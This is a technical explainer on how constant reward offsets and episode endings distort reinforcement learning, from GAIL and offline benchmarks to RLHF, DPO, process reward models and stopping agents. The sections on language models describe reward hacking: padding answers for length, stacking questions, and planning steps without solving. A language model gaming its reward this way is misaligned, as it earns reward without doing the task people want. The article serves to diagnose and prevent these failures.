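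A method with a built-in bias towards long episodes passes EarlyTerm+ and fails EarlyTerm−. A bias towards short episodes gives the opposite result. Either task alone would be a nearly useless test, because a method could pass it just by having the right one of these two biases.

The arithmetic also shows how severe a failure can look. An agent that acts at random lasts 3.875 steps on average. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, an agent that never leaves in EarlyTerm− scores

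$$\frac{-10-(-3.875)}{-2-(-3.875)}\approx-3.27$$

An agent that leaves immediately in EarlyTerm+ scores only about −0.31. Freire and colleagues cut off negative scores at −1 to keep them comparable with scores on other tasks.

They trained each method with 15 random seeds. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or not at all.

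The preference-based method varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching expert performance and others doing no better than random. Freire and colleagues attribute this to comparing segments of equal length. Every step in a task has the same true reward, so the constant is the only thing to learn, but equal-length segments always tie. The constant is therefore the flat direction in the fit, and the comparisons don't move it from its initial value. Whether the agent stays or leaves then depends on the random initial weights.

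Lunar Lander shows the effect of endings in a less artificial task. Wang and colleagues note that the usual version ends an episode after a crash, which by itself encourages an agent with non-negative rewards to avoid crashing. With those endings, two versions of GAIL roughly matched the human expert's average of 254. With all early endings disabled, both did worse, one averaging 170 and the other −69. The main results table and the appendix differ on which version got which score.

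Removing the endings doesn't lower every agent's score, since an agent that copied the expert's actions without using any reward scored 100 in both versions. Wang and colleagues' own methods, which give more reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's, still averaged 238 and 257. The recordings therefore contained enough information for an agent to learn to land without help from the endings, but GAIL did not use it reliably.

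When only a successful landing could end an episode early, learning a reward for the absorbing state raised the two GAIL averages from −7 to 110 and from 4 to 186, but both remained well below the expert.

### Offline data can give the task away too

The recordings an offline system learns from may already reveal most of the task. Shin and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a widely used collection of such recordings. They replaced every reward in a dataset with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. The table shows some of their results with one common algorithm, averaged over three seeds.

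| Dataset | True reward | Average reward on every step | Zero on every step | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately skilled agent | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, random play | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, moderately skilled agent | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D, medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

In Hopper, the constant average reward did slightly better than the true reward on both datasets. It also beat zero reward on all five Hopper datasets that Shin and colleagues tried. A survival bonus would produce this result, since the average reward in Hopper is positive. With three seeds, the evidence is only suggestive.

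Episode endings can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because every episode there has the same length. More likely, this algorithm copies the recorded behaviour when all rewards are zero, and copying a moderately skilled agent already gives a good score. In the maze, the recorded journeys go to many different places, so copying them doesn't take the agent to the right one.

These baselines change how a reward-learning result should be interpreted. On the first Hopper dataset, a reward learned from comparisons reached about 94% of the score obtained with the true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets 0%, but the constant average reward reached about 104%. In the medium-sized maze, the learned reward reached 86% and both constant rewards did worse than a random policy, so the comparisons must have contributed something there. Shin and colleagues used a 20% loss of performance under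 uninformative rewards as their threshold for choosing tasks to test reward learning on.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On some datasets, even the negated reward led to good policies. They attribute this to the pessimism of offline algorithms, which can't try unfamiliar actions and so often give low value to anything outside the recorded data. The agents therefore learn to stay close to the recorded behavior.

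If the recordings of a hopping robot stop whenever it falls, the states just before a fall lead to places where the algorithm has no data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids them, which keeps the robot upright whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues removed the markers for terminal states from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained on wrong rewards, so the places where the recordings stopped were enough to produce this effect without the markers.

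The effect was strongest in datasets where longer episodes also had higher returns. In HalfCheetah, where all recordings last 1,000 steps, training on wrong rewards usually did about as well as copying the data, or worse. Results were also worse when the recordings came from a variety of policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways, and only some of them were good.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much a dataset gives away. If J* is the best achievable return and J_wrong is the lowest of the true returns achieved with zero, random and negated rewards, their score is

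$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^*-J_{\text{wrong}},\,0)}$$

With a best return of 100, the score is 1 if the worst of the three agents earns 0, 5 if it earns 80, and infinite if it earns 100. A high score means good performance on this dataset is poor evidence for any learned reward.

Fixed-length simulators don't necessarily avoid the problem. Li and colleagues made datasets from 15 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, cutting off failed attempts after 500 steps and marking successful ones as terminated. Even when trained with wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally succeeded at least as often as an agent that copied the data. A builder therefore has to check how the data were recorded as well as how the simulator works.

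### Benchmarks in 2026

The same task name can refer to a version with or without early endings, so it is hard to tell how many benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 still have this weakness without knowing which version the researchers used. Dsouza mentions a setting, terminate_when_unhealthy, that turns off early endings in the MuJoCo robot simulations, and seals, a sister project from the maintainers of imitation, provides fixed-length versions of many of these tasks.

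*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses the same benchmarks as earlier imitation research, including MuJoCo, and scores agents from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the teacher. On such a scale, an agent trained on Kostrikov and colleagues' uninformative reward would score about a third in Hopper with early endings, so a score of 0.4 there would mean much less than it seems to.

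*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) scores agents in simulated mazes with a penalty for every step before they reach the goal. If episodes also end at the goal, a constant reward of −1 matches this scoring rule exactly, but if they continue, a constant reward gives the agent no reason to go there. A constant-reward baseline would show how much episode endings affect the scores in either case.

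### A test protocol

A builder can find out how much the endings contribute, and whether the fitted constant is causing trouble, with the following tests:

1. Train policies on constant rewards of +1, 0 and −1, using the same algorithm, training time and ending rules as for the learned reward.
2. Fit the reward model several times to the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and train a policy on each fit.
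3. Add a range of constants to each fitted reward, on live steps only, and train a new policy for each constant.
4. Plot the average episode length beside the true return for every policy. If the task has no known true reward, have people rate complete episodes.
5. Repeat the tests with early endings disabled.

Any normaliser that subtracts the mean has to be off in the third test, because it would remove the added constants. An algorithm that rewards random behaviour gives the agent a small survival bonus even when the added constant is 0. The range of constants should include the tipping point if the builder can estimate it, and otherwise extend to at least a few times the typical difference between fitted rewards.

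The following numbers are invented to show what the results might look like. A robot has to walk across a room, a fall ends the episode, and the time limit is 1,000 steps. In each version of the task, a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Reward used for training (invented results) | Steps per episode | Score, falls end the episode | Score, endings disabled |
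|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Constant +1 | 990 | 35 | 2 |
| Constant 0 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant −1 | 20 | −2 | 1 |
| Method A, first seed | 985 | 88 | 81 |
| Method A, second seed | 22 | −1 | 79 |
| Method A, second seed, 1 added to every reward | 980 | 86 | 80 |
| Method B | 975 | 37 | 3 |

The constant +1 reward scores 35 because the robot learns to stand still without falling. Method B scores barely higher, and its score drops sharply when episodes no longer end early, so there is no sign that it learned anything about walking. In the usual test, method B still beats the second seed of method A, which did learn to reward walking.

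The two seeds of method A perform almost equally well with endings disabled, but very differently when a fall ends the episode. That pattern suggests a wrong constant, as does the next row, where adding 1 to every reward fixes the second seed. If adding constants had made no difference, the builder would have to look for another cause, such as a reward model that fits the comparisons badly or a policy that got stuck early in training.

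Scores across the full range of constants show how far off the constant can be before performance suffers. If the score stays high from −2 to +2, the fitted constant is unlikely to matter. If it drops sharply close to 0, the system works now but may fail after the next retraining. A builder who uses the true return to pick the best constant gives the system information that the raters didn't provide, and shouldn't report the result as if it came from comparisons alone.

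Episode length helps distinguish between failures. In a task that ends in success, long episodes with a low return suggest that the agent is loitering, while short ones with a low return suggest that it is ending episodes without succeeding. In a balancing task, long episodes are necessary for success but are weak evidence of it (see the second row of the table).

A learned reward may also score badly with endings disabled because the reward model's training data included no clips of what happens after a fall. The builder should collect comparisons that include such clips and refit the reward before concluding that the method is at fault. If the agent trained on the true reward also fails, the fixed-length version of the task may be harder to learn.

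For an offline system, the builder should test random and negated rewards as well as constant ones, as Li and colleagues recommend. If all of them do well, the system can learn the task from the recordings without the true reward, and trying a different dataset will be more informative than running more seeds.

Otherwise, a handful of seeds is the minimum. If the average reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, all three of three fits will have the right sign one time in eight, and the problem will go unnoticed. With five fits, that happens one time in 32. Fitting a reward model usually takes much less compute than training a policy, so a builder can fit twenty and compare their average rewards on the same recordings before choosing a few for policy training.

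## Language models: whole-answer scores, per-token rewards and stopping

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ends its answer by producing a special end token. Like the corridor agent, it therefore controls how long its episodes last. Whether a constant offset can distort that choice depends on whether the reward arrives once per answer or once per token, step or turn.

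### One score for the whole answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the first arrangement. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to give each prompt x and answer y a single score r(x, y). During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote an answer to a prompt and received the score, and the episode ended.

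If the fit adds a constant c to every score, an answer receives c once, whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000. Each answer counts as one step, so every episode has the same length and the same-length condition holds. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a separate constant c(x) undetermined for each prompt.

Such systems also penalise the language model for drifting away from a reference model ρ, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old. For each prompt, the training maximises

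$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right]$$

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the form of the best policy. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its score over β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\rho(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

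Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^{c(x)/β}, so this factor cancels. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and scores 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting 5 from both scores, to get −4 and −3, leaves these probabilities unchanged.

The constant also cancels in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same constant to every score in the group changes neither the differences from the average nor the standard deviation.

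Both results assume that the algorithm doesn't discount rewards from one token to the next. If it does, the constant matters again. With γ = 0.99 per token, a score of −3 is worth −1.83 at the start of a 50-token answer and −0.41 at the start of a 200-token answer, so the longer answer is better. If the same answers score +3, the values are +1.83 and +0.41, and the shorter answer is better. Ziegler and colleagues used γ = 1, which is also the default in Hugging Face's widely used implementation of the PPO training algorithm, according to its documentation, *PPO Trainer*.

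### Giving zero a meaning

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change InstructGPT's comparison loss, so its developers set a bias in the reward model before reinforcement learning to give answers written by labellers an average score of 0. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier set the average score of the starting model's own answers to 0.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an earlier OpenAI project on summarising posts, shows how much the constant can vary without such a step. It reports reward-model scores for three model sizes, each trained from four random seeds. For the middle size, with 2.8 billion parameters, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. The highest and lowest scores varied by about as much, which suggests that all the scores shifted together. Accuracy on the validation comparisons varied little, with a standard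 deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The scores within a single model had a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the arbitrary constant varied more between seeds than the scores did within one model.

For the KL-regularised optimum, none of this matters. It matters once the system compares a score with a number that doesn't move with it.

### Fixed scores for unfinished answers

A fixed score is usually a penalty for answers that don't end properly. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to story continuations without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and to summaries without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The N+ reproduction gives −1 to any summary without an end token, because its reward model is trained only on the score at that token and a summary without one has no valid score.

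If the fitted reward model happens to score good answers at −3, unfinished answers, which get −1, score higher. Hugging Face's trainer has an option that avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward model's score for an unfinished answer. The table compares the two rules for a reference model that leaves 10% of its answers unfinished, with β = 0.5. It assumes that the reward model scores an unfinished answer 0.5 below a good one before any penalty.

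| Rule for unfinished answers | Share unfinished if good answers score −3 | Share unfinished if good answers score +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a score of −1 | 86% | 0.2% |
| Subtract 1 from the score | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Under the first rule, adding 4 to every reward-model score changes the optimal policy from one that mostly rambles to one that almost always finishes. Under the second, the constant is added to both kinds of score, so it cancels out and the optimal policy stays the same.

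Subtracting a penalty also has a weakness, because the penalty is applied to an untrained output. In the N+ reproduction, the outputs at ordinary tokens were almost always negative, which would usually help. But in its printed example, the output was 0.24 at the last token before the end token and 0.65 at the end token. The penalty has to be larger than any accidental advantage from such an output.

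A fixed score for unfinished answers is safe if it lies well below what good answers earn. Normalising to labellers' demonstrations makes −1 one point worse than the average demonstration, but it only fixes the average over all prompts. On a hard prompt where every finished answer scores about −3, the model still does better by not finishing. GRPO doesn't help here, because if three finished answers score −3 and one unfinished answer scores −1, subtracting the average of −2.5 gives the unfinished answer +1.5 and the finished ones −0.5. One remedy is to score unfinished answers a fixed distance below the worst finished answer to the same prompt.

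Constant offsets also affect score thresholds. If a product shows an answer only when its score is above 0, retraining the reward model can shift the scores and change how often the product shows an answer, even when the ranking of answers stays the same. Such a shift doesn't affect a product that picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

Switching between reward models is harmless if the choice of model depends only on the prompt, since all the answers to a prompt then share the same constant. If the choice depends on the answer, a difference between the models' constants can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one model scores answers containing code, another scores the rest, and the first model's constant is 3 points higher. The language model then gains 3 points by adding code to an answer that doesn't need it. Taking the lower of two models' scores can fail similarly, because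 the constants affect which model's score is used.

### A constant on every token

If the reward model instead scores every token and the answer's score is the sum, adding a constant c to every token's reward changes the score difference between two answers with ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ tokens by c(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). Comparisons between answers of different lengths therefore provide some information about c. Language data includes such comparisons without any padding or special sampling, because answers to a prompt rarely have equal lengths.

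The fitted rewards reflect whatever best explains the labellers' choices, including any preference for length. If 73% of labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and it has 100 more tokens, the fitted reward for those extra tokens is 1 in total, or 0.01 each. At that rate, another thousand tokens would add 10, but the labellers may have liked the look of a fuller answer without meaning to value length that much.

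The KL penalty gives little protection. Take a reference model that stops with probability q after each token, and suppose that length is the only thing that affects the reward. The best policy gives answers of length ℓ a weight proportional to

$$(1-q)^{\ell-1}\,q\,e^{c\ell/\beta}$$

These weights shrink as answers get longer only if c is below −β log(1 − q), which is about βq. If answers average 200 tokens, q is 0.005. At β = 0.05, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the limit is about 0.00025 per token. The labellers' constant of 0.01 is forty times this limit, so the best policy writes until something cuts it off. Even a constant of half the limit doubles the average answer to about 400 tokens. Real models don't stop at a constant rate, so these figures are only a rough guide to how small a harmful constant can be.

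Comparing only answers of equal length would keep labellers' preference for length from affecting the fitted reward, but the builder would then have to choose the constant offset c. A compromise is to include pairs of unequal length and tell labellers clearly whether extra length is useful, though this relies on them following the instructions.

Averaging can create a mismatch between reward fitting and PPO. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) defines an answer's reward as the average of its token rewards, but gives each token its own reward during PPO training. If only the average enters the comparison model, c cancels from the fit, as it does for equal-length clips. PPO then sums the token rewards, so the answer's total includes c once for every token.

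A per-token constant can also arise in a system that uses whole-answer scores. PPO code usually stores a reward for every token. Each token gets a small KL penalty, and the last also gets the answer's score. The N+ reproduction includes an optional step called reward whitening, which subtracts the mean of these rewards, divides by their standard deviation and adds the original mean back. If a 50-token answer has a final reward of 4.5 and zeros elsewhere, the mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.63. Each zero becomes 0.09 − 0.09/0.63, or about −0.05. This penalizes each extra token unless the padding after shorter answers is whitened in the same way. Hugging Face's trainer leaves the option off by default.

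### Length bias from other causes

Answers also grow longer under whole-answer scores, where a constant offset cannot be the cause. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. The reward model has learned from its training data that longer answers tend to be preferred, so its score rises with length. Subtracting the same number from every answer's score does not change how much the score rises with length.

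Reward models don't all have the same length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, measuring how often each scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one. Some of the solutions were rewrites at least two to three times as long as the originals.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
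| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was verbose. The researchers' correction brought its two figures to 45.8% and 46.6%, which removed the gap but left the model no better than guessing. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the same correction raised the verbose figure to 75.5% without lowering the concise one. Penalising length on the assumption that every reward model favours long answers could make four of these five models worse.

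Testing a reward model before reinforcement learning may not be enough to rule out a length bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large reasoning model, reports that the reward models used in training favoured longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. Fixes that looked adequate offline often failed during reinforcement learning, so the developers monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model when the policy began to exploit it.

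The training loss can also make answers longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, attributes one case of correct answers growing steadily longer to averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch, which gives a long answer more total weight than a short one. It recommends averaging within each answer first. That advice needs testing on the system at hand. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the ordinary policy gradient gives every token equal weight. Dividing the loss by each answer's length means that training discourages each token of a long wrong answer less strongly, which can also encourage length.

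Many builders respond with an explicit length penalty. The simplest version subtracts λ for every token, which is a deliberate step cost. Li and colleagues found that for every λ they tried, the model soon shortened its answers at the expense of the task. They instead multiply the reward R by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average length of the group's answers and α sets the strength. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, their method scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens for standard GRPO. Cutting answers off at 4,000 tokens during training lowered the score to 32.5.

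Multiplying the reward makes its zero point matter again. Li and colleagues' analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but raw reward-model scores aren't confined to that range. Take α = 1 and two answers that both score −3, one half the average length and the other one and a half times the average. The method turns their scores into −2 and −1.2, so it now favours the longer answer. Anyone applying the method to learned scores should first map them to positive numbers in a way that doesn't depend on the fit's arbitrary constant.

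### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward through probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x), the denominator of that formula, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. DPO therefore doesn't require a choice of per-answer constant.

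The remaining log ratio is a sum over tokens, so length still affects the score. If two answers have an average log ratio of 0.02 per token and β is 0.1, a 100-token answer scores 0.2 and a 300-token answer scores 0.6. DPO then predicts that 60% of labellers prefer the longer one. The model can't add a constant to every token's log-probability, since the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. However, it can make the end token less likely, which slightly raises the probability of the other tokens. Training on the preferences of labellers who like long answers encourages this change.

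SimPO, a related method, drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Without one, a plain sum would heavily penalize length, because log-probabilities are never positive. At an average of −1 per token, 100 tokens sum to −100 and 300 tokens to −300, while both averages are −1. Averaging removes this penalty but creates a smaller incentive to pad answers with predictable text. Adding 50 tokens at −0.1 each to the 100-token answer raises its average from −1 to −0.7.

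The N+ reproduction compared DPO's implied rewards with an ordinary reward model on the same data. DPO predicted preferences less accurately at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One suspected reason is that its loss covers every token while the ordinary model's covers only the end token, but the experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

### Adding, averaging or taking the worst step

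For maths and other reasoning tasks, a process reward model scores each step of a solution. It usually learns from labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, so its zero isn't arbitrary in the way a comparison-trained model's is. But that zero may still be unsuitable when the step scores are added together.

Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and the model adds two trivial steps scored 0.9 each. The table shows how the added steps change the solution's total score, first with the original step scores and then with 1 subtracted from each.

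| How the steps combine | Effect of padding | Effect with 1 subtracted from each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 → 3.9 | −0.9 → −1.1 |
| Average | 0.70 → 0.78 | −0.30 → −0.22 |
| Minimum | 0.3 → 0.3 | −0.7 → −0.7 |

When step scores are summed, adding a constant to each one can change whether padding raises or lowers a solution's score. An average or a minimum shifts by just that constant, however many steps there are, as a whole-answer score does. With averaging, high scores on easy steps can still hide a mistake.

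*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect positive step scores. Even a wrong solution often has many correct steps before the first serious error, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, and models trained on that data score steps too highly. Summing these scores rewards the policy for taking more steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models using either the sum or the minimum of the step scores. With the sum, training collapsed near the start. In an example from training, the process reward model scored the opening planning steps above the steps that carried out the plan, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, the models performed about as well as models trained on checked final answers, after 30% as many training steps. The best model was also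 trained on checked answers for a tenth of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% over five maths benchmarks.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues replace the strict minimum with a weighted sum that gives low-scoring steps more weight:

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

Adding c to every step's reward leaves the weights unchanged, and because they sum to 1, the total rises by exactly c for any number of steps. But using the minimum can favor shorter answers, since another step can lower it but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies cut their answers to one step or none, and changed the baseline they subtract to discourage the one-step answers.

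Summing per-step rewards can suit a reward whose zero is meaningful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so a certain step earns 0 and a less certain one earns a negative reward. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct sum to −0.51, and three steps at 90% sum to −0.32, so the shorter solution scores higher. If errors are independent, this ranking is right, because the shorter solution has a 73% chance of containing no mistake, against 60% for the longer one. But the model could also raise its score by cutting steps that a reader needs.

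*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the sums but compares each answer's running total at position t with the average total of all answers that reach that position, including itself. The constant adds ct to each of these totals, so it cancels. After the other answers have ended, the longest one is compared only with itself and gains nothing from the extra length.

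### Conversations and agents that decide when to stop

The same problem can arise across turns in chat systems. Knox and colleagues point out that systems such as ChatGPT learned scores from comparisons of single replies and then trained the model to maximise each reply's score separately, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. A constant c added to every score is harmless in that setting. If a developer later uses the same scores to optimise whole conversations, each further turn adds another c. Training then favours prolonging the conversation if replies average +2, and ending it if they average −3.

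Subtracting a group average removes this effect only when all the conversations have the same number of turns. If conversation i has nᵢ turns and the group's average is n̄, an offset of c(nᵢ − n̄) remains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) computes one group-relative advantage per conversation and applies it to all of the model's replies. Reward hacking persisted, including the stacking of several questions in one reply. The stacking also appeared in single-turn training, where the model can't gain reward by prolonging the conversation, so it is weak evidence of a survival bonus.

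Tool-using agents are often trained without per-turn rewards. *EPO* (2025) assigns 0 to every turn but the last, which earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and applies no discounting. An agent trained this way has no incentive to delay or to hurry. Developers who want it to stop promptly have to penalize delay, and the zero point of the final reward then matters.

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) does this through discounting. Its policy checks a partial chain of reasoning at regular points and either waits, for a reward of 0, or stops. Stopping at checkpoint t earns γ^t if the action chosen from the partial reasoning matches the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a match is 60% at checkpoint 3 and 70% at checkpoint 5. With γ = 0.95, stopping is worth 0.51 at checkpoint 3 and 0.54 at checkpoint 5, so waiting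 is better. If a learned score had added 1 to every stopping reward before discounting, the values would be 1.37 and 1.32, and the policy would stop at checkpoint 3. If it had subtracted 1, both values would be negative and the policy would do best never to stop. The agreement label avoids this problem because it has a natural zero.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) studies agents that decide how many tools to acquire. It shows that when an agent wrongly stops or continues, it loses the difference between the payoff from stopping now and the payoff from the best available continuation, and that these losses add up to its total loss. Adding a constant to every final payoff doesn't change these differences, but subtracting a constant for each tool does. For example, if the payoffs are 0.50 with no tools, 0.58 with one and 0.60 with two, the agent should acquire both. Subtracting 0.03 per tool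 changes the payoffs to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.54, so the agent should stop after one.

Adjusting a constant until the average episode has a sensible length doesn't ensure that the agent stops for good reasons. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that tool-using agents seldom use their own judgements of the evidence to decide when to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, whether or not the evidence was useful, and agents that were told their budget stopped near the deadline. On several models, the stated budget matched or beat an enforced stopping rule on task success, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference in stopping behaviour. Those experiments changed the instructions rather than the reward, but a per-turn constant also doesn't depend on what the agent has found. A builder can test for this problem by giving the agent the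 same task with a useful source and with one that keeps failing, and checking whether it gives up on the failing source sooner.
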